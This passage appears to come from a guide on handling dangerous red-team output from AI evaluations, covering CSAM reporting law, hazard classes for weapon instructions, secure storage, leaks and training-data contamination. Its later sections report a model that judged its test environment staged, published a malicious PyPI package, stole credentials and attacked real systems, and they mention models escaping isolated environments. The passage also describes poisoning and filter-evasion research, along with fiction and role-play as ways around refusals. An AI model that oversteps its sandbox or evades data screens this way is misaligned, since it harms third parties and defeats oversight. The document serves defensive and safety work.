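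This law doesn't require providers to search for such material, so the company in the example doesn't have to scan its other 19,000 outputs. Section 1466A is also not on the list of offences that trigger the duty to report. An obscene cartoon of a child could therefore be illegal to possess even though the company doesn't have to report it, while a realistic image would normally require a report. Testers shouldn't try to decide for themselves which kind of image they have.

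A "provider" in this law is, roughly, a company that offers the public a way to communicate online or to store and process data. Companies with AI chatbots or image generators already send reports as providers. A university laboratory or a small testing contractor may not count as one. This matters because CounselStack's *18 U.S.C. § 2258B* describes a legal shield that prevents anyone from suing or prosecuting providers for carrying out their reporting and preservation duties. The shield doesn't cover intentional misconduct or recklessness, and it protects reporting and storing an image, not deliberately trying to generate one.

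Until 2024, providers had to preserve what they reported for 90 days. Thorn considered this far too short, because a report must go from the company through NCMEC to the police before anyone can investigate. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures on Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, extended the period to one year from the date of the report. It also requires storage consistent with the Cybersecurity Framework, a set of security practices published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

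Section 2258A also requires providers to store the files in a secure location and to limit employees' access to what is needed to comply with the preservation rules. A provider may keep the material for longer, but only to reduce or prevent the online sexual exploitation of children. A company seems to have only a weak argument that using the images to improve its graders serves this purpose, because the same subsection limits employees' access.

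The REPORT Act sets stricter rules for the companies that store such images for NCMEC. They must encrypt the images end to end, let as few employees as possible have access, and undergo an independent security audit every year. These rules don't bind an AI company preserving its own test output, but they are a good model for it.

The preservation rules require a provider to keep the image for a year, but a person relying on the defence for fewer than three images must not keep it at all. The provider can rely on the legal shield, but a university that copied the provider's procedure might lose the defence. Someone who relies on the defence by reporting the images rather than destroying them must report to a law enforcement agency, but NCMEC is a private non-profit organisation. If a team outside a provider chooses to report, it should therefore have its lawyer contact the police or the FBI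 directly, as well as reporting to the CyberTipline. It should keep nothing unless the agency asks for it.

### Why a test report needs a label

People can easily misread NCMEC's 2025 figures on reports involving AI. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports, of which 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* breaks down the 1.5 million.

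| What the AI-related reports concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in training data, reported by Amazon AI Services | over 1.1 million |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and a written prompt | over 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a written prompt | over 145,000 |
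| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Some use of AI, but unclear what | over 133,000 |

In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received 485,000 reports with the "Generative AI" box ticked, up from 67,000 in 2024. Amazon filed 380,000 of them after scanning training data, and said that none involved AI-made images. Newspapers and politicians took the total as a count of AI-made abuse images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, January 2026) explains that the reporting form had only one box for generative AI, which companies ticked for several different reasons.

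Amazon compared training data with hashes of known abuse images, and deliberately set the matching so loosely that it produced many false alarms. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn Amazon's reports didn't include the file or even its hash. Amazon defended its caution in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, and said that scans of training data can't supply the same detail as tools for consumer products. NCMEC says Amazon's reports improved significantly in early 2026.

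The breakdown has no separate row for red-team output. A report with the AI box ticked and no explanation would look as if a user had generated CSAM, and an analyst might spend time looking for a suspect and a child. NCMEC passed more than 53,000 urgent reports to the police in 2025, so wasted time could delay help for a child in danger. The Tech Coalition's standard template for reporting AI-generated CSAM to the CyberTipline covers images from red teaming. For these images, it makes clear that they came from a test and that there is no typical suspect or victim.

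A company should be careful with the second part of that statement. An image model can reproduce the face of a real child from its training data or from a photograph that a tester uploaded. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM since it began tracking it in 2023. Unless the company has grounds to rule out that the image shows a real child, it should report that it knows of no victim, and describe any uploaded photographs and what it knows about the training data.

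Calling the work a "safety test" doesn't excuse a deliberate attempt to make CSAM. Testers who use that label in a report to the authorities disclose what they were doing, so their plan needs to show that they weren't seeking the image.

### Handling the two images

Suppose the company in the invented evaluation is a US provider. Its automated grader flagged 20 images as sexual and marked two of them "possible minor". A reviewer opens one of the two and sees a realistic picture that appears to show a child. The testers had requested only images of adults.

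1. Stop. The reviewer closes the image, and the test lead halts the whole run, including any automated attack that is still producing pictures. Nobody opens the second image to compare it, because the grader's mark is reason enough to treat it in the same way. A third image would put the company outside the limit of the possession defence.

2. Do not copy or forward anything. That rules out screenshots, downloads and attachments to a bug report. Sending the picture to a colleague for a second opinion could count as distribution. The reviewer writes down the run number, the two attempt numbers and the time, and describes the content only as "apparent CSAM".

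3. Isolate the files where they are. An administrator removes everyone's access without opening or moving the files, and pauses automatic deletion and any copying to other systems. The logs need the same treatment as the image folder, since they may hold the same pictures.

4. Tell the named person. This is the lawyer or child-safety lead whom the plan chose in advance. The reviewer telephones and describes the problem in words. The named person then decides whether there is an apparent offence, with outside legal advice if necessary, and arranges support for the reviewer. If another company runs the model, the named person gives it the identifying number of each request, but never the image, because that company may hold its own copies and have its own duty to report.

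5. Report both images to the CyberTipline, on the same day if possible. The company uses the Tech Coalition's template and gives the model's version, the prompts, the time, the purpose of the test and a contact person. It also reports that only the grader has assessed the second image. After reporting, section 2258A allows the company to give the images only to law enforcement agencies and NCMEC, or to others as legal process requires. It can't send them to a consultant or an academic partner.

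6. Preserve the material for one year. If the company reports on 1 February 2027, it keeps the images until 1 February 2028, along with the prompts, settings and other accessible files that help to explain them. The prompts and settings could be enough to recreate the pictures, so they need the same protection. Two named employees might have access, with a log of every time they use it.

7. Delete the images when the duty ends. Before doing so, the named person checks that no investigation or court case requires the company to keep them. Deletion has to include the logs and backups. The company keeps a short written record of what happened, without the images or anything that could recreate them.

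In the UK, steps one to four would be much the same, but the American rules on preservation would give no protection. The named person should contact the police and follow their instructions on whether to keep or destroy the files. A company that operates in both countries shouldn't send the images from one to the other, since that may itself be an offence.

The company can resume the rest of its evaluation once the named person agrees, but it should first find out why a request for images of adults produced one of a child. If a certain wording or setting caused it, continuing with the same prompts would make it hard to call the next image an accident.

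Engineers usually check a repair by repeating the prompts that exposed the fault, but here each run would be a knowing attempt to produce a prohibited image. The company therefore has to remove the two prompts from every automated test and check the repair indirectly. One test can check whether the model still produces pictures of clothed children when asked for adults, and another whether its filter blocks sexual images of people who are clearly adults.

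## Dangerous technical instructions: judging the hazard and limiting who reads them

The company knows what to do with its two images as soon as a reviewer recognises what they appear to show. The 80 technical answers are harder to handle because nobody can tell at a glance how dangerous they are. A page of instructions for a chemical weapon may be correct, or it may contain a mistake that makes the product harmless or kills whoever tries to make it, and the tone is equally confident either way.

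The law is also looser on technical text about weapons. People in the United States and the UK can usually keep it, as libraries and chemistry departments do, although secrecy, export and terrorism laws make important exceptions. The company therefore mostly decides for itself how strictly to guard an answer, based on whether the answer is true and whether anyone would learn something new from it.

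In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this kind of risk an information hazard, which he defined as a risk that comes from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme, lists several kinds. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that creates risk even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to especially dangerous facts, even if those facts are already known.

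Graders can easily create attention hazards. A thief who steals 80 unmarked answers still has to find out which ones work, unless the thief also gets an expert's spreadsheet that marks three as correct. A note explaining how to fix a wrong answer is more dangerous than the answer. Scores and comments therefore need at least as much protection as the answers.

Having experts read the answers is also a risk, because the experts can learn from them. They learn little from an answer that repeats a textbook and the most from one that is both correct and new, which is the kind that the fewest people should read.

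### Questions that set the handling class

Five questions decide most cases, and a team can ask them in an order that puts off the reading for as long as possible.

The prompt usually shows how severe the worst realistic use of an answer would be, so nobody has to open the answer. Severity should outweigh everything else, because small doubts about accuracy add up. If an expert is 90% sure that each of ten answers is wrong, and the judgments are independent, the chance that at least one answer works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A company can accept that risk for ten phishing scripts, but not for ten answers about a pathogen that spreads between people.

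The hazard class should depend partly on whether anyone could undo the damage after a leak. The owner of a stolen password can change it, and a software company can patch a flaw, although customers who ignore the update stay vulnerable. A cyber answer can therefore move to a lower class once most users have installed the patch. Nobody can withdraw a method for making a poison, so the protection on a biological answer shouldn't drop automatically on a set date.

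Staff shouldn't check whether a passage is already public by pasting it into a public search engine or another company's chatbot, since that creates copies outside their control. If the model is on general release and the prompt still works, anyone can produce the answer again, so restricting access to the saved answer achieves little. The company then needs to protect the prompt and fix the model urgently. Before release, the company can still limit the capability itself. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber capabilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

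An answer can add to the hazard by joining scattered steps into a usable method, even if every sentence in it is already public. It saves the reader the work of finding the steps, choosing between conflicting versions and putting them in order. A reviewer who looks up each sentence separately will find all of them and wrongly conclude that the answer adds nothing. Several answers can also combine into a usable method, so one person should review all the answers on a topic together before anyone gives them a low hazard class.

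*Is it accurate?* This comes last because judging accuracy usually takes an expert, but some answers are easier to check than others. The cryptographer Matthew Green discusses two AI-found attacks on encryption in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). One runs in a few hours against a weakened version of its target, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The other is a subtler speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help confirm it, but experts often still have to check that the theorem states the intended claim.

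A tester can similarly run a piece of attack software on an isolated machine without studying how it works, but if the attack succeeds, the company now has a tested weapon. In chemistry and biology, the equivalent experiment could mean making the dangerous substance, so accuracy is usually a matter of judgment. Even a good specialist may misjudge whether a beginner could follow the instructions.

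### Sorting the 80 answers

The numbers below are invented, like the evaluation itself.

| Handling class | What it holds | Answers | Who may read the text | What the general test record shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Nonsense, refusals that the grader misread, school-textbook facts | 45 | The project team | Full text |
| Limited | Accurate public information that could help with a serious but local crime | 23 | Staff who need it for the repair | Topic and label |
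| Named readers | Accurate answers that are new or join up scattered steps; unpatched software flaws | 10 | Two named experts | A score |
| Sealed | Detailed answers on weapons that could kill thousands, or that may contain nuclear secrets | 2 | Government specialists, or experts they approve | A reference number and a date |

All 80 answers start in the named-readers class, because the company can lower a class later but can't undo access that people have already had. The test lead reads only the prompts and seals two answers because of their topics. One expert then reads the other 78, and a second expert reads the ten that the first considers most serious. This takes 88 readings, compared with 160 if both experts read all 80 answers.

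With fewer readings, 68 answers depend on one person's judgment. The second expert could also read seven of those 68, chosen at random, which brings the total to 95 readings. If the two experts disagree, the answer keeps the higher class until someone else decides. Each prompt gets the same class as its answer.

### How evaluators limit reading

Restricting access to vetted experts is the most common safeguard, but a vetted expert could still misuse the material. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although he died before any trial. This risk is a reason to keep the list of readers short, even when everyone on it has been vetted.

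A rubric lets experts record a judgment without recording the method. They might score whether each stage is present, whether the stages are in the right order, and whether a beginner would notice the errors, entering only a number for each. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a 2025 trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

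People with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The card reports these scores without the plans, so readers learn that the model helped a great deal but not how. The groups were small, with margins of about 13 percentage points on each score, and outsiders can't check whether the rubric gave credit for the steps that matter most. A good rubric for such a task also lists the critical steps, so it belongs in the same class as the best answer.

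When an answer is split among several graders, none of them reads all of it. They can check individual facts, but they can't tell whether the parts fit together, which may be the most dangerous thing about the answer. Someone still has to judge the whole answer, but that person could work from the other graders' scores and read only the passages that connect one stage to the next.

An AI grader can further reduce how much humans read, and by late 2026 the best models have enough scientific knowledge to make this practical for a first pass. The team should run the grader on its own systems and tell it to return only a score, because a written explanation would be another hazardous document. Wan and colleagues found large disagreements between automated graders, which is a good reason to keep an expert for the most serious cases.

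Government has to run the evaluations on classified subjects. Anthropic's system card says the company doesn't run its own nuclear evaluations. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear warheads, evaluates the models and gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic doesn't publish the results.

This protects the secrets well, but it leaves engineers, like those at Thorn, to repair failures they can't see. The NNSA partly solved this problem by writing a list of warning signs that wasn't too secret for Anthropic's staff to read. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, and in August 2025 it reported 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

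The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has kept its questions and the names of the models it tested private. In May 2024 it reported that several models could answer more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training. It gave the models colours as code names, which also kept would-be attackers from learning which one to use.

VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. A company whose model fails such a review may be unable to tell its customers why.

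### Secrecy, export and terrorism law

US law has no general ban on possessing weapon instructions. Section 842(p) of Title 18 makes it a federal crime to teach or distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the person intends them to be used for a violent crime or knows that the recipient intends to use them that way. A tester who gives an answer to an approved grader is well outside the statute.

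Nuclear information is the main exception. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons and on the production of their nuclear material, unless the government has declassified it. No official has to classify the information first, so lawyers call it "born secret". Anyone who passes it on with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help another country can be imprisoned for up to ten years.

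Courts have not settled whether this applies to someone who works out a secret independently. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. A journalist had pieced the article together from unclassified documents and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the question. A model that assembles weapon details from public training data raises the same question.

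A company with such an answer can't easily find out whether it is accurate. Under Energy Department policy, people with clearances may not confirm or deny that publicly available material contains classified information, because confirming it would itself reveal something. Staff without clearances should seal the answer and have a lawyer contact the department. They shouldn't try to correct the answer or compare it with other sources.

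Export controls affect who can read the material. The US Export Administration Regulations restrict unpublished technology for making certain goods, including some with uses in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States can count as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident. A company may therefore need a licence before an expert on a work visa can grade an answer.

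The rules exempt information that is already public and research that scientists intend to publish. A company that keeps a new answer secret for safety reasons can't rely on either exemption. It should check the nationality rules for the named-readers class before the test starts, while it can still easily choose a different expert.

The UK's law is broader. Section 58 of the *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to a terrorist, or to view it online. The maximum sentence is 15 years. The prosecution doesn't have to prove that the person supported terrorism. In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords narrowed the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation. This excludes things like published maps and timetables, but would clearly include working instructions for a bomb.

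Section 58 has a defence of reasonable excuse. One example the Act gives is that the person didn't know, and had no reason to believe, that the document contained such information. A reviewer who comes across bomb instructions in a folder of abusive text might rely on this, but only until they recognise the material or see the grader's label. A red teamer who asked for the instructions can't rely on it.

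The other examples are journalism and academic research. A university group is therefore in a better position than a company, the reverse of the US reporting rules for CSAM. The Act's list of excuses is open-ended, though, so a court could accept a company's safety test as a reasonable excuse. Once a defendant has produced enough evidence to raise the defence, section 118 requires the prosecution to disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This helps the defendant considerably in court, but it doesn't prevent an arrest.

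The testing defence that ministers can now create for image generators doesn't cover this risk, because section 58 isn't among the offences listed in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The list does include possessing a manual on child sexual abuse, so Parliament was willing to cover one kind of written instructions. As the list stands, a UK company could have a minister's authorisation to test for illegal images and still have to rely on an untested excuse when it tests for bomb-making advice.

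Ministers can change the list by regulations, and adding section 58 would be sensible, since the government wants developers to test for this danger. Until then, a UK team's best protection is a record, made before the test, of the test's purpose, who approved it, who may read the answers and when the team will destroy them. Keeping bomb instructions on a tester's personal laptop would be very hard to excuse.

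### The cryptography findings of 2026

In 2026, tests of AI models began to produce technical findings that were certainly accurate and new. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank logins, messages and software updates secure. Researchers had found both attacks with a model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic published both because neither affected any system in use.

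Later findings did affect such systems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those only staff use, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

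The government had already warned the public on 2 December. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to quantum-resistant cryptography, but did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries. US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

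Even this vague warning created an attention hazard, because it alerted attackers that there was something to find. Yet people won't replace their encryption without a reason, and replacing it takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. Until an organisation switches, a spy can copy its encrypted messages to read later, and switching afterwards won't protect those copies.

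According to VandeHei, at least three companies had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, that they were progressing much faster than expected toward breaking encryption. They hadn't done so, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The NSA reportedly wanted more than secrecy, and the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

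VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, in a report The Jerusalem Post published as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One source said Anthropic paused in October. But Anthropic published new results on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind much quantum-resistant encryption, so the pause either didn't cover that work or began after it was finished. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

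The same sources said the NSA was considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry would need security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see any significant finding first. It isn't clear whether these would be legal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

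Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, objects to slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use, especially if people need time to fix them. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attack and review, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that interest.

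The joint statement is some of the best evidence for Goldwasser's view. If two companies found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could probably do the same, and a pause in the United States wouldn't stop a laboratory elsewhere. The case for a pause is that a company can't lose a method it hasn't found, and even a few months would let more organisations switch. That case is strongest if the companies' security is weak, which outsiders can't judge.

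Goldwasser's argument is also more persuasive for cryptography than for biology. Cryptography already has replacement standards that don't share the newly found weaknesses, so defenders who learn of a flaw early can switch to them. If someone finds a new way to make a pathogen more dangerous, defenders may have no comparable response for years. A company could reasonably keep testing its model's code-breaking while refusing to let it design pathogens at all.

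The proposed clearances would also make findings harder to check. US security clearances normally require citizenship, and many of the world's leading cryptographers are not American. If only cleared staff could read a suspected attack, the company might have to check it without the people best able to find errors.

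## Storing artifacts and keeping them out of public systems and training data

The company allows only two named experts to see the ten most useful technical answers. This restriction covers only the copies the company knows about, and its software has usually made several copies before either expert opens a file.

### Where the copies land

When a model gives a tester a harmful answer, the server that runs the model may log the exchange. If another company owns the server, the answer is already outside the tester's control. Anthropic's published policy, for instance, has allowed it to keep inputs and outputs for up to two years when its systems flag them as breaking its rules, and red teamers write prompts that break those rules. An outside evaluator should therefore agree on retention terms with the provider before the test.

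The test harness, the software that sends the prompts and records the answers, makes the next copy. The UK AI Security Institute's tool Inspect saves its logs on the machine running the test unless the tester chooses another location, so a dangerous answer may end up on a laptop by default. The harness then sends the answer to a grader. If the grader is a commercial model, a second provider receives the answer. A script copies the answer and its score into a spreadsheet, and the backup system copies the log overnight.

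Five copies of each of the test's 20,000 outputs makes 100,000 copies, even if nobody is careless. The total includes every output because graders miss some of the harmful ones. People then make more copies.

| Place | How the artifact gets there | How to keep it out |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's or grader's log | Automatically, with each request | Run the models on the company's own servers, or agree that the provider keeps nothing |
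| Tester's laptop | Default log folder; downloads | Write logs straight to the restricted store |
| Chat and ticket tools | A tester pastes the answer into a bug report | Paste a reference number instead |
| Spreadsheets | A script exports the text with the scores | Export only labels and reference numbers |
| Screenshots and phones | Someone captures a striking result, and the phone copies it to a personal account | Show the reader's name across every page |
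| Backups | Scheduled copying | Keep a separate backup with its own keys and deletion date |
| Outside vendors | Contractors receive files to label | Let them use the company's viewer, and send no files |

If the harness puts a unique random string in each log entry, staff can look for stray copies by searching the chat tool, the ticket system and shared drives for the strings, without reading any answers. The search will miss screenshots and passages that someone copied without the string. Ordinary hashes are worse because changing one character changes the hash completely.

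### Controls on the store

A separate store for the artifacts is the first control to build, because the other controls depend on it. The store has its own accounts, and the company's search engine, general backups and training systems can't reach it. This prevents accidents, such as an engineer's script copying artifacts when it collects every log on the network, but it doesn't protect against people who have permission to use the store.

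Encryption protects the files if someone steals a disk or breaks into the hosting company, as long as the thief doesn't also get the key. The keys should therefore be in a different system, under a different administrator, so that neither administrator can read the answers alone. Encryption gives no protection once an authorised reader has opened a file.

Access should belong to a named role and expire. If ten people can open the store all year, a stolen password would work on 3,650 person-days, while limiting each person to five days a year reduces that to 50. Expiry also cuts off contractors who have left but whose accounts nobody closed.

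A viewer that shows an answer in a browser window without a download button stops copies from collecting on laptops. A determined reader can still photograph the screen, although printing the reader's name across the page makes that riskier. The viewer also has to be quick, because if opening an answer takes three approvals and half a day, the experts will start sending each other screenshots, and the company will be worse off than before.

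Access logs help only if somebody reads them. The second expert in the running example has 17 answers to read, so a log that shows 60 file openings should lead to a phone call that day. Someone outside the testing team should check the logs, because the team's lead may be the person who opened the files.

The harness should automatically assign each output a handling class when it saves it, based on the prompt's topic. If the class depended on the grader's verdict, harmful answers that the grader missed would go into the ordinary folder. Anything made from an artifact, such as a translation or a summary, should inherit the artifact's class until a person lowers it.

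Small teams can use existing software instead of building all this themselves. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes Coop, a free review tool that an organisation runs on its own servers. Coop includes review queues, records of decisions and a channel for reporting to NCMEC, but the organisation still needs someone who can secure the servers.

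### Three leaks through open doors

There is no publicly known theft of a large archive of red-team output from an AI company. This is weak reassurance, because a company might not notice or announce a theft. Most documented leaks of similar material have been mundane.

In March 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding an open database that belonged to GenNomis, a South Korean image generator. It held 93,485 images and text files, including prompts. Many images were sexual, and some appeared to show very young people. The database had no encryption and lacked even a password, which would have kept out casual visitors.

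Scale AI, which hires contractors to label data and improve chatbots, used public Google Docs for some of its work. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that it could open 85 of these documents, totaling thousands of pages, about projects for Meta, Google and xAI. Other files listed contractors' names and private email addresses. Anyone with a link could read the files and, in some cases, edit them. Scale had not restricted access to people in named roles, and it responded by switching off public sharing.

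The third leak came from the share button in xAI's chatbot Grok, which put the user's conversation on a web page with its own address. Forbes reported in August 2025 that search engines had listed more than 370,000 of these conversations, some of which contained instructions for making drugs and bombs. xAI should have put the pages behind a login, or at least marked them so that search engines would leave them out. Red teamers are especially exposed to this kind of leak because a share link is the easiest way to show a colleague a successful attack.

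None of these leaks required any skill to exploit, so restricted storage and a ban on public links seem a better use of a small budget than an elaborate encryption system. The priorities change if the archive contains something a foreign intelligence service would want, such as an unpublished attack on encryption.

### The package that left the test

The model can also send an artifact out itself. One of the three break-ins that Anthropic found in its July 2026 review began this way. Anthropic had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment.

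Inside the exercise, the model found setup instructions for the fictional company's new programmers, which included installing a software package from PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. No package of that name existed. The model reasoned that if it published one, the company's machines would install it. After failing to get a phone number to open an email account, it found an email service that didn't require one, registered with PyPI and uploaded a malicious package.

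The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it. In that time, 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems.

Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet. It then decided that the environment was staged, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Anthropic's July account described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. But its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings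 were real.

The network should have blocked the upload regardless of what the model believed. Anthropic said it could have helped to check every route to the internet before the test, watch the logs in real time, and review transcripts and network records more thoroughly. It also thought that a prompt stating which systems were in scope might have been enough to keep the model off the internet.

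A team can easily do the first of these checks by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment before each run. It can also give the model a private copy of the package registry, so that anything the model publishes stays on the team's own systems. In another of the incidents, a fictional company had the same name as a real website, and the model attacked the real one. A team can avoid this by giving fictional companies web addresses with endings such as ".test" and ".example", which internet standards reserve so that no real website uses them.

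Somebody has to watch the outgoing traffic while the strongest models are being tested, with the authority to stop it, because these models can escape even an isolated environment. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had done so through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets.

### What companies disclose about their own storage

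OpenAI's (2026) model card for its CSAM image classifier, published on 16 November, devotes a chapter to data handling. OpenAI needed real abuse images to build the classifier, and Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that a partnership with NCMEC let it train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. They also point out that other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders can't compare their practices.

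This is a special case, though, because the images came from a body with legal authority to hold them, and OpenAI used them to build a detector. The card does not cover where OpenAI stores its red teamers' output.

Little public information is available on that wider question. Anthropic stated in July that its cybersecurity evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to customer data or its sensitive internal systems. Its account doesn't cover where the transcripts go afterwards, who can open them, or whether anyone checks the access logs. Anthropic searched its old runs within days, so it evidently keeps a large, easily searchable archive, which helped the investigation but would be equally useful to an intruder.

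Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of the storage system would help someone break in. But a company could safely disclose how many people have access, how long access lasts and whether an outside auditor has tested the controls. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that fear of criticism or liability keeps developers of child-safety tools quiet, and the same fear probably discourages companies from disclosing how they control access to evaluation material.

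### When a cloud company holds the files

Most companies rent their storage. If one of the two images of an apparent child is on a rented server, the cloud company is holding it too. A cloud company that doesn't know what a customer has stored doesn't knowingly possess the image, but it has to report the image once it learns of it.

The *Safe Cloud Storage Act* would give some hosts firmer protection. The U.S. Senate's version would bar lawsuits and criminal charges against an "approved vendor" over its storage of CSAM, but only cloud companies under contract to a law enforcement or prosecuting agency can qualify. The bill would not protect AI developers or the hosts that store their test output.

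Even for approved vendors, the liability shield doesn't cover intentional misconduct, recklessness or ordinary negligence. The negligence exception is large, since most people who sue over a data leak allege negligence.

The bill is not yet law, as far as the record shows. BillTrack50 listed it in June 2026 as "held at the desk" since 21 May, which means the House of Representatives had received it but hadn't sent it to a committee. If the House doesn't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

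The bill's encryption and audit rules resemble those that the REPORT Act sets for NCMEC's storage companies. The bill also has terms that an AI company could copy into its own storage contract. A vendor may open the files only with the agency's consent and for technical support. It must list every employee who has had access, and keep the files in the United States unless the agency agrees otherwise.

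### How test output enters training data

Developers train models on text collected from the web by automated programs called crawlers. Anything a crawler can open may end up in the training data, including a shared chat page or a folder of logs in a public code repository. Anthropic's published transcripts reached the training data of Claude Opus 4 this way. Test output can also come from inside the company, when an engineer collects old logs as examples of conversations without knowing that some came from red teamers.

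A canary string is a marker, usually long and random, that is placed in a document and meant to keep it out of training data. Before training, the developer's software searches the data for known canaries and removes any document that contains one. The method takes little work, but it can fail even when a developer runs the search. Someone may quote a transcript on a forum and leave out the string. Software that cleans web pages may delete the string as clutter, or split a long transcript so that only the first piece contains it.

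BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models, has carried a canary since its release. Parts of it still accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the model (2023), and OpenAI left the benchmark out of its results.

Testers can detect such training afterwards with the exposure measure from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini et al., 2019). A tester generates many random strings in the same format as the canary and measures how probable each one is under the model. If the real canary ranks r-th among N strings, its exposure is log₂N − log₂r. With 1,024 strings, ranking first gives an exposure of 10, and ranking in the middle gives 1. A model that had never seen the canary would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of ranking it first.

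The measure requires access to the model's probabilities, which many companies don't offer to outsiders. A low score is weak evidence that a model wasn't trained on a transcript, because the model can learn from the transcript without memorising a random string in it. A high score can also mislead, because people discuss well-known canaries online and the model may have learned the string from a discussion without ever seeing the test.

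Developers also use filters that judge the content itself and remove whatever looks harmful. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso and colleagues (October 2026) tested how reliable such screening is. They told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and they let it practise against the screen. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by writing fiction and role-play.

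Leaked test transcripts are a milder threat than text optimised to get past a filter. But red teamers routinely use fiction and role-play, which are among the best-known ways to get around a model's refusals, and this framing may also get their transcripts past a filter unintentionally.

### Data that is harmless until something joins it

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) show in *Homeopathic Learning* how a team can wrongly approve a doubtful batch of data after training a small model on it and seeing no bad effect. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on the lists, and it never answered in German.

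Next they added 100,000 ordinary lists that the original model had written for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Extra training on the 5,000 lists alone didn't have this effect. Training on 20 times as many of those lists, without the ordinary ones, produced a rate of at most 4%.

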